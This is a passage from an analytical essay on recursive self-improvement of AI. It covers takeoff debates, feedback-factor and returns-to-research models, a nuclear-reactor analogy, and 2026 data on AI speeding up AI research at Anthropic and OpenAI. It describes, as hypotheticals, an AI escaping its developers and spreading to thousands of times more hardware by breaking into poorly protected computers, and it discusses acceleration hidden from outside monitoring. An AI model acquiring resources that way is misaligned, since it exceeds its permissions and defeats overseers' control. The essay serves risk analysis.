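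Drexler thinks that people could guide and monitor such a system from outside its fast inner loop without slowing it much. That would reduce the danger of a single AI suddenly escaping its developers. But his list of risks includes services that help people build dangerous agents, and the bottleneck argument still applies to his system. In the ten-step example, a different company could provide each step. If nine steps were already instant, a company that made the tenth step ten times faster would raise the total speed-up from 10 to 100. Drexler's alternative to the self-improving agent is therefore also a plausible way for RSI to begin.

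Language models partly fit both views. One model can write code, summarise papers and analyse results, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But companies run many copies of it on separate tasks and combine the outputs, much as Drexler described.

### Working without a theory

In Chicago in December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built the first nuclear reactor by piling up layers of graphite and uranium. Fermi had calculated that the reaction could sustain itself once they added the 57th layer, and he was right. Yudkowsky pointed out that someone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 could have caused a disaster. AI researchers are in a worse position than Fermi because they have no equivalent calculation.

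Yudkowsky's "major nightmare scenario" involves programmers who are good at finding tricks that work without fully understanding why they work. They build a program that is less intelligent than they are but much faster. It starts to improve itself, reaches the level of a very clever human, figures out how intelligence works, and then improves much faster. The programmers would have had no reason to treat their last trick differently from the ones before it.

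Hanson drew a different conclusion from the lack of a theory. In a 2010 post, he compared minds to cities. Nobody understands at a deep level why New York works so well, or expects a brilliant theory to make one city suddenly far better than all the others. Cities improve because people gradually get many details right, and Hanson expected the same of minds. This is a good objection to the idea of an AI that redesigns itself from scratch. It is weaker against the idea of a missing part, because a small addition to a system that mostly works already could still change it a good deal, as a single bridge can change a city.

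The lack of a theory also matters more for the ingredients of a mind than for the steps of a research process. A laboratory can time each step of its own research. If nine of the ten steps were instant, its staff would know which one was holding them up and would probably be spending heavily to speed it up. The jump from 10 to 100 might surprise whoever wrote the component, but it should not surprise the laboratory. But if a learning program lacks some way of modelling itself, nobody can time the missing ingredient or tell from the program's failures that only one thing is missing.

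Not knowing what a component could enable is also a poor reason, by itself, to suspect it, as the dispute over rebuilding EURISKO showed. Researchers can't prove that a new memory module would be harmless in every future combination, but they can't prove that about a faster sorting algorithm either.

### Whether a completed system could grow quickly

Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that computer hardware had advanced far beyond AI theory. Processors performed about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, and nobody knew how to use the extra speed for thinking. He called this unused capacity an overhang. He imagined an AI whose next set of improvements would take fifty years. It might finish much sooner by breaking into badly protected computers or renting more of them legally. A program might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes,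 whereas ancestral human brains took about five million years to grow fivefold.

He did not assume that more hardware always helps. Ten thousand times as much computing power might make an AI improve only ten times as fast, and a bad design would gain very little. Cyc, for example, would not have worried him even with a Moon-sized computer to run on.

Much of that spare capacity is now in use, because AI companies have filled large data centres with language models. But these companies could switch the machines to something better, so a new design might quickly get a great deal of hardware if it came from one of them or impressed one of them. Data would be harder to find. Companies already pay human experts billions of dollars a year to produce training material, which suggests that the existing supply does not meet their needs.

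The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computing power, so a component that looks like a minor improvement on one graphics card might be much more important in a large data centre. This could lead to an accident, but the surprise would be for whoever ran the large experiment, probably a company that was already trying to build more powerful AI.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips, shows how much computing better algorithms can save. The final training run of its DeepSeek-V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million on more powerful chips. But DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Better algorithms can therefore reduce the amount of hardware needed and still require a data centre. Forethought's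 *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that algorithms that work best at large scale could support an argument either for or against a software-driven intelligence explosion, depending on the other assumptions.

Some people who worry about takeoff have more modest expectations than Yudkowsky did. One commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* expected software to improve between tenfold and a thousandfold over 6 to 12 months before slow changes to hardware became necessary. People would then have months rather than days to respond, which is still very little time.

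### Byrnes's brain in a basement

All of this evidence comes from language models, and Byrnes expects the most dangerous AI to be something else. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered yet. His evidence is the human cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units with broadly similar structure. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, so he thinks the learning algorithm can't be very complicated. The same algorithm allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets without any redesign.

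Byrnes guesses that an AI based on this algorithm could learn to think at a human level and speed on something like one gaming graphics card. He thinks most of the work will go into making the new design useful at all. From that point, researchers might need no more than 30 person-years to reach superintelligence, and perhaps much less. He puts the time between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence at two years at most, and would not be astonished if that whole transition happened during a single training run.

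This is the most direct argument that component research could lead to an accident. Byrnes thinks reaching human-level AI depends mainly on progress by researchers who experiment with small models and publish their papers and code. A neuroscientist or programmer could therefore contribute the crucial idea long before anyone considered the work dangerous. But RSI has only a minor role in his account. He expects an AI capable of excellent AI research would already be good at almost everything else, so self-improvement would only shorten the last stage.

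In a comment under the post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed. He expects people to build a weaker, less efficient version of any new design first, probably combined with language models. They would run it on large clusters, where it could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also pointed out that a simple core does not guarantee quick development. Someone could explain the essentials of a modern language model in about 30 pages, but developing them still took many years of work.

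Byrnes also compared his new design to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled Go player and very little more to become far better than any human. Greenblatt estimated that going from skilled to superhuman still took 30 to 300 times as much computing power. He added that earlier Go programs, which imitated people and used human rules of thumb, had already played quite well. Byrnes answered that language models were like those earlier programs. Greenblatt replied that, if so, language models would automate a large share of human work before the new design arrived, which is very different from the "brain in a basement" scenario.

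Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small steps, each of the brain's innovations must have been useful when it appeared. There might be 20 of them, and researchers who had found only some might get an AI that was very expensive, or about as capable as an unskilled person. Someone else replied that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but a person who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. This is the best defence of the missing-part argument in the discussion, but it applies mainly to people trying to copy the brain.

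Byrnes cited the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, to show that valuable ideas can stay undiscovered for a long time. He expected language models to help in the search for the new design, but only as ordinary research aids, like search engines. If they help much more than that, the discovery is more likely to come from a well-equipped laboratory than from a basement.

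His low estimate for computing power is not absurd, though it rests largely on his own views about what the brain computes and no working system supports it. One estimate in the discussion put the cost of a training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime at only about $200,000 already. If someone found an algorithm as efficient as the brain's, thousands of organisations could afford to use it.

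### Which premises survive

The first premise holds for the research loop, because any process with several steps has a slowest one, and removing it is worth more once the others are fast. The second is partly true. Narrow research has supplied some very valuable parts, but data and many small improvements have mattered too, and nobody knows how much is still missing. The third is true, but it is a reason to suspect components in general, not any specific one. The fourth holds for companies with large data centres, but the claim that a hobbyist has enough hardware depends on an algorithm that nobody has found.

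For a small team to complete a mind by mistake, all four premises would have to hold in their strongest form. The gradual accumulation of automated research tools requires much less. If companies keep automating separate steps of AI research, a tool that removes the last slow step could speed up the whole loop severalfold, even if its makers only wanted to avoid tedious work. Whether the loop then keeps accelerating depends on how much each gain contributes to the next.

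## How strong the feedback must be to sustain itself

Suppose somebody makes AI slightly better at AI research, and call that improvement one unit. The better AI helps to find further improvements worth k units, where k is the multiplication factor. Those lead to another k² units, and so on, so the total is 1 + k + k² + k³ + ... If k is 0.5, the gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which fade away and add up to 2. For any k below 1, the total is 1/(1−k). If k is exactly 1, each round brings as much as the last, and if k is above 1, each round brings more, so the gains do not fade.

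A component that adds 0.1 to k can therefore be almost irrelevant or decisive, depending on where k was before:

| k before | Total from one unit | k with the component | Total from one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1.05 | no limit |

At a feedback strength of 0.5, the component raises the total by a quarter, an increase its makers might struggle to detect. At 0.85 it triples the total, and at 0.95 it pushes the loop past the threshold where it sustains itself. The ten-step example had the same pattern within a single project.

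Feedback can speed up research substantially even when k is below 1. If people supply one new unit of improvement in every round, progress eventually settles at 1/(1−k) units per round. With a k of 0.85, research would be almost seven times as fast as the same people could make it without feedback, but it would gradually stop if they stopped working.

Many useful components barely affect k. An algorithm that halves the cost of training a model provides a large gain once, and k determines how much further improvement follows. To raise k, a component has to make later gains produce more improvement. An automatic test might do this if it let a laboratory adopt AI-written improvements without waiting for a person to check them.

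### The comparison with a nuclear reactor

In a reactor, k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that Fermi raised his reactor's k to 1.0006. Radioactivity then doubled every two minutes and had risen about 16,000-fold when he shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

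Fermi's reactor would have been far harder to stop if k had been 0.65 percent higher. Splitting uranium releases most of its neutrons immediately and a small share of them seconds later. At Fermi's setting, the reaction needed the late neutrons to sustain itself, so it could grow only as fast as they arrived. At the higher k, the immediate neutrons would have been enough, and the doubling time would have dropped from minutes to about a second or less.

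AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* explains that Yudkowsky's comparison with AI is about how a nuclear pile suddenly goes from inert to reactive. Adding material does little until the pile reaches critical mass, after which the reaction runs much faster than the people who assembled the pile can act.

Fermi's reactor illustrates the threshold well, and how much the length of each round matters, but it is a worse guide to what happens afterwards. In AI research, k could fall as the loop continues because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and nothing similar happens to neutrons during a half-hour run. It could also rise as AI takes over more of the work.

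### Returns to research

Economists have a standard model of research that gets harder, and several recent papers apply it to AI. Let A be the quality of AI software, such as the amount of useful work that AI does with a given amount of computing power, and let E be research effort. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort always adds the same amount to A, so the percentage gain shrinks as A grows.

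While people do all the research, E grows only when companies hire more researchers. Once AI does all of it, better software also increases E, because the same computers can run more AI researchers. If E grows in proportion to A, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. In this fully automated case, with a fixed stock of computers, r corresponds to k.

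*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates for three areas of AI research, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

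This schedule is less certain than the threshold. A λ of 1.40 means twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but economists usually assume λ cannot exceed 1. Halving both λ and β would leave r unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up would then take about 32 months.

The estimates of r are uncertain too. For one of the three areas, the 90 percent interval runs from 0.38 to 2.7. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from extra chips, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which would tend to make them too low.

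Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, reached similar figures in 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists a range of 1 to 4 from Davidson's work with Daniel Eth, and a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from his work with Thomas Houlden. Other researchers estimated only 0.83, based on computer chess.

### Where the loop stands now

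AI does not yet do all AI research, so r alone does not determine today's k. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) multiplies three quantities: how much research effort improves software, how much better software improves AI's abilities, and how much better abilities add to research effort. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even if computing power and human staff stay fixed.

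This estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, to measure ability. Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The estimate assumes a return to research of 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. With these figures, the loop sustains itself if one more point makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

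For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above a model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold speedup over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded, which corresponds to a k of about 0.56. At that value, an improvement and all the further improvements it led to would add up to a little over twice the size of the original.

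However, the 9 percent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been rising. If it had risen steadily from zero, the benefit of the latest point would be about 17 percent, which is above the threshold. But they also think the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold speed-up would halve both percentages.

The threshold is just as uncertain. In one estimate they cite, software efficiency improves tenfold a year. If the other figures stayed the same, the threshold would drop to about 7 percent, and the loop would already have crossed it. But research inputs have probably also grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

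Tadepalli doubts that one number can describe the quality of AI software. The standard model assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any brilliant one. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

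If computing power and human staff stay fixed, the feedback sustains itself only if AI efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but progress is still limited by how fast people do theirs. If only capability improves, the same computers have to handle more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows.

Tadepalli calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. The return for efficiency is 1.07, so doubling the total research ever done makes AI slightly more than twice as efficient. The estimate for capability relies on METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. If METR's tasks are representative, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. The resulting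 return for capability is 3.45.

The inputs are uncertain enough that either condition could fail. Tadepalli drew them at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws.

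If so, the components to watch may be unremarkable ones that reduce the compute needed to run models. The central estimate of the efficiency return is just above the threshold, and a fall of about 6 percent would take it below. The return depends on how easily further speed-ups can be found, so a single one would barely change it, but a tool that made speed-ups routine could raise it.

### What a narrow system could accelerate

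For the loop to sustain itself, AI must be good at improving AI but need not be good at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues show this by separating narrow ability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad ability, which produces value in the rest of the economy. Only narrow ability appears in their condition for a self-sustaining loop. AI software could therefore improve faster and faster while AI remained mediocre at most other work. This answers Yudkowsky's objection that an AI able to automate research would have to be generally intelligent, but only if research consists mostly of tasks that a program can check.

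A system that improves only one part of the process will probably speed up progress briefly and then stall. Suppose that training a model involves two stages that cost the same, and an AI can improve only the second. Making the second stage ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by a factor of 1.8, and making it a hundred times cheaper cuts the total by a factor of 1.98. Even if the second stage were free, the total cost would only halve. Some stages also have little room for improvement. For example, low-level code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency.

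Ord also expects limited gains from an AI that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold, the program that gives a language model its tools and working procedure. Each round could take seconds, but the scaffold accounts for only a small part of the model's ability, so the gains should soon run out if the model itself stays the same. On this reasoning, a self-editing coding agent would be unlikely to achieve runaway improvement unless its discoveries were also used to train new models.

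### Lost gains, ceilings and delays

Laboratories do not use every improvement that AI could give them. Experiments fail, reviewers run out of time, and some ideas never reach the next model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes these losses in a version of k:

R = χa/σ

Here, *a* measures how much an increase in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives development, and σ (sigma) measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1.

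The AI researcher Nathan Lambert's phrase "lossy self-improvement" fits a loop with a low χ. According to METR, Lambert reserves the term RSI for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so a loop that loses most of its gains would not qualify. A low χ is only partly reassuring, because component makers can find ways to reduce the losses. If a better testing tool lets a laboratory use three quarters of its potential gains instead of half, R rises by half, which could take it from 0.8 to 1.2.

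Burtsev simulated the loop with different values of a, a half-year delay before each gain feeds back, and a fixed ceiling that makes progress harder as AI approaches it. Without feedback, human-level AI arrives after 24 years, a figure that Burtsev chose to match surveys of experts:

| Feedback | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| R always below 1 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
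| R briefly just above 1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| R starts at 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| R starts at 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The dates mean little because Burtsev picked the inputs to illustrate different outcomes. But the third row shows that crossing the threshold does not guarantee an explosion. R peaks at about 1.06 and falls below 1 again well before human-level AI, though even this brief episode brings superintelligence forward by decades.

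Delay limits how fast a loop can grow even after it crosses the threshold. In Burtsev's model, with a half-year delay, a small gain would take at least about six years to double if R were 1.06, but could double in little more than six months if R were 2. Adding researchers and chips would bring the loop closer to these limits, but only a shorter cycle could let it grow faster than they allow.

Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. Many models of RSI assume continuous feedback, and some of their curves reach infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that this cannot happen if the generation time never falls below some minimum, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date. If the generation time kept halving, from 12 months to 6 to 3 and so on, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years. In practice, training AI models and building chips takes time.

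Ord therefore expects progress to speed up as AI replaces people and the rounds get shorter, then to continue at a fast but steady percentage rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally to level off. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, also expect an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows how high it would go before flattening.

### Computing power, data and experiments

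Feedback has to be stronger to sustain itself in models that hold computing power fixed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power available to AI, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of about 3. If companies stopped buying chips and chips stopped improving, AI software would have to make up the rest to keep that pace. In reality, companies also spend money earned from better AI on more chips, which adds a slower feedback loop.

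The computing needed for experiments may be the tightest limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other development work. A million AI researchers would be of limited use if they all had to wait for the same computers. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so its 49 percent figure could be too optimistic about acceleration.

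Whether the feedback can sustain itself depends heavily on whether researchers can learn from small experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit by themselves. They would reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor, and companies would then train larger models that needed larger experiments. However, researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, and AI might find better ways to do so.

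Some algorithms also need more computing power before they help. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which ability equals the computing power used in training multiplied by the smaller of that computing power and the quality of the algorithms. With a fixed stock of chips, better algorithms then improve AI only up to a point, and further improvements have no effect until someone builds more data centres.

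Data could be another limit. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, Davidson argues that AI will learn to learn from far fewer examples, as people do when they learn to drive as teenagers in about 20 hours. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies that much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Running a large computing cluster or choosing good research projects depends on experience that people have never written down, and collecting it could add years.

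Reed's objection is strongest for general abilities. An AI that speeds up a training program can measure the result within hours and learn from it, so the narrow loop needs less human data than most other work. But companies still need experts to design the exercises. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, told Transformer that there are "only so many" top specialists to hire.

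Training also takes time, and large runs can last three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model without repeating its whole training, though nobody has shown how much they can improve it this way. None of these limits clearly rules out acceleration, but they make very fast acceleration harder because a feedback loop can only run as fast as its slowest essential step.

### Whether there would be a warning

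If k rose slowly enough, AI research would visibly accelerate before the loop could sustain itself. Research would settle at 1/(1−k) times its speed without feedback, which is 5 times when k is 0.8, 10 times when it is 0.9, and 20 times when it is 0.95. Neutron counts in an unfinished nuclear pile rise in the same proportion, so Fermi's team measured them as the pile grew and predicted which layer would make it critical.

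Those speeds, however, are for a loop that has had time to settle. At a k of 0.95, reaching 90 percent of the full effect takes about 45 rounds, or more than 22 years at six months each. Early on, a loop just below the threshold looks much like one just above it. After five rounds of feedback, one unit of improvement has become 5.3 units if k is 0.95 and 6.8 if it is 1.05. Ordinary variation between projects could easily hide that difference. If k rose from 0.8 to 1.05 within a few years, the acceleration would lag well behind that rise.

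Another reason rapid progress is a poor signal is that, as Burtsev points out, more money, staff and chips can make AI improve quickly without changing R. The shape of a progress graph also depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

A sudden jump would give less warning. In Burtsev's model, a scientific breakthrough can create new room for improvement and raise R immediately. If a discovery took k from 0.6 to 1.5, the earlier record would contain no sign that it was coming. The gain per round would then double in less than two rounds, which is about five months if each round is a three-month training run, or less than two days if each round takes one day.

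A small component is unlikely to cause a jump that large. A component that adds 0.1 to k can push it past the threshold unnoticed, but by itself it can raise k to at most 1.1. At that level, the gain per round takes about seven rounds to double. If each round took three months, people would have nearly two years before the pace of improvement doubled. The danger is that the stronger AI would use some of that time to raise k further or shorten the rounds.

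Such a delay helps only if someone is monitoring. Burtsev's model also allows several organisations to cross the threshold together when none could do so alone. Suppose one unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to another 0.6 units there and 0.5 units at the other through published papers and shared code. Each laboratory would measure its own k as 0.6 and conclude that it was safe, although the combined figure is 1.1.

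A hidden project would be harder still to detect. Chan and colleagues note that companies use their newest systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research without outsiders knowing. Estimating k requires figures that are mostly private, such as how a company divides its spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. A programmer who publishes a tool for running experiments cannot find out whether k is 0.5 or 0.95 at the companies that adopt it.

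## From code completion to AI research

In 2026 some AI companies began to publish measurements of how much AI contributes to their own research. The systems they measured grew out of a translation program and a product that completed lines of code. These systems are the clearest modern test of an accumulation accident, in which people automate parts of AI research for separate reasons until the gains start to reinforce one another.

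### A translation program and what came of it

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, which Google researchers designed to avoid a delay in earlier translation networks. Networks such as the LSTM processed a sentence one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer compares every word directly with the others, in a calculation called attention. During training, a graphics chip can do this for all the words at once, which made much larger networks practical. The researchers tested the transformer on translating English into German and French and on parsing English sentences, and they hoped to extend it to images, audio and video. In a footnote, they credited a code library built by two of them with "massively accelerating our research".

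A translation transformer has one part that reads the original sentence and another that writes the translation word by word. OpenAI kept the writing part, about half of the design, and from 2018 trained it to predict the next word of ordinary text. Larger versions gained abilities that nobody had specifically trained them for. OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-3, released in 2020, could write simple Python programs from a short description. This looks like the least planned step between translation and automated research.

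OpenAI then deliberately trained a model to write code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes the result, Codex, a GPT model that the company trained further on Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A user typed the first line of a function and a comment about what it should do, and Codex wrote the rest. To score it, the researchers wrote 164 short problems with automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8 percent of them on a single attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. When Codex made 100 attempts at each problem, it solved 70.2 percent of them at least once.

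The gap between those scores explains much of what happened later. A model that is usually wrong can still be useful if a program can pick out its correct answers. Software projects already had large collections of tests that could help do this, which people had written to catch their own bugs.

OpenAI's researchers also analysed the hazards, including insecure code and users who trusted the output too much. They expected Codex to make software only somewhat cheaper at first, because engineers also spend time talking to colleagues, writing specifications and upgrading old systems, but they thought the economic effects could grow as the models improved. People who build AI divide their time similarly, so the same reasoning would have predicted that AI development would speed up slightly at first and more later.

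### How suggestions turned into agents

GitHub put a version of Codex into Copilot, which suggested code as programmers typed. From 2023, engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, copied short snippets from chatbots into their text editors. In 2025 they began using coding agents, which could edit whole files. By mid-2026 the agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents. These stages come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 article.

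A coding agent is a language model inside a scaffold that lets it open files, run commands and read the results. The model writes a change, the scaffold runs it, and any error message goes back to the model, which tries again. With a chatbot, the engineer had to run the code and report the results back.

That addition seems to have mattered a great deal. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged into the company's shared codebase stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, even though chatbots could write snippets during the second half of that period. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. A program that runs commands is trivial by itself, so this fits the argument that a small part can make a big difference to a nearly complete system. But the models were also improving quickly, and we can't tell from the graph how much each change contributed.

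One measure of that improvement is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7's was about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6's was 12 hours.

As the tasks got longer, they began to include the routine work of AI research. In one test, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible. The model has to rewrite the code, time it and try again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic warns against treating the result as the speed-up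 to expect in real training.

Agents also took over repairs. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation. Claude tried one setting after another until it found an obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

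Agents gave researchers similar help at OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took their problems to agents, and one team dropped the sessions and used the time to improve the research systems in other ways. This is how improvements would accumulate without anyone needing a plan for recursive self-improvement.

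In April 2026 Anthropic had a group of Claude agents run a whole research project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared their findings. Anthropic scored the answers on a scale from 0 percent, the weak model's own performance, to 100 percent, the performance of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. However, people had chosen a problem with a clear score, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

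### What the laboratories count

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure is a share of lines, so a line of routine setup counts as much as a line that changes how a model learns. It may also be too low, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's work and other software generated some of the remaining lines.

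The share of code written by agents can overstate how much human work has been automated. If agents write code that nobody would have bothered to write before, their share rises even if people write as much as ever. For example, in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes for a class of errors in Anthropic's systems, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but without Claude the company would probably have left most of the errors alone.

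Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic can do, on standard economic assumptions and if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. In a common formula for combining different kinds of work, if coding has a weight of one third, eight times as much coding doubles the total, because the cube root of 8 is 2. But if half of the extra code is padding, the total rises only about 1.65 times.

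Researchers' own estimates are higher. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that AI had made them 20 percent faster. Later data in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggest that newer tools speed programmers up, although the trial method has become unreliable.

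Self-reported gains from AI also depend on whether people are asked about speed or value. When METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI at work, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but estimated that the value of their work had increased by only 1.4 to 2 times. Someone who finishes three times as many reports does not necessarily produce three times as much value for their employer.

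In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents worked a combined 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than the people did. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) explains that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The total includes time that agents spend on dead ends or on trying the same thing in parallel.

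Each OpenAI researcher who runs experiments was also running more of them in August 2026 than at any time since records began in January 2025. This measure is more directly related to the speed of AI research, which depends a good deal on how quickly people can try ideas. But OpenAI had acquired many more chips in the meantime, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

### Whether progress itself has sped up

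All of these figures measure activity, but the models that interpret acceleration depend on whether AI is improving faster as a result. The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

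METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this estimate on scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), those scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

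The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

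METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when it began. If the guess is right and the pace has risen to 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution.

Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, and it means that publishing the best evidence about whether the research loop is accelerating may speed up the loop.

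*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that for overall progress to double, people at Anthropic must be working perhaps ten times as fast as they would without AI, since progress also depends on computing power. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The tenfold figure depends on a simple model and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A doubled pace also does not show that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, because a loop with a k of 0.5 would eventually settle at the same speed.

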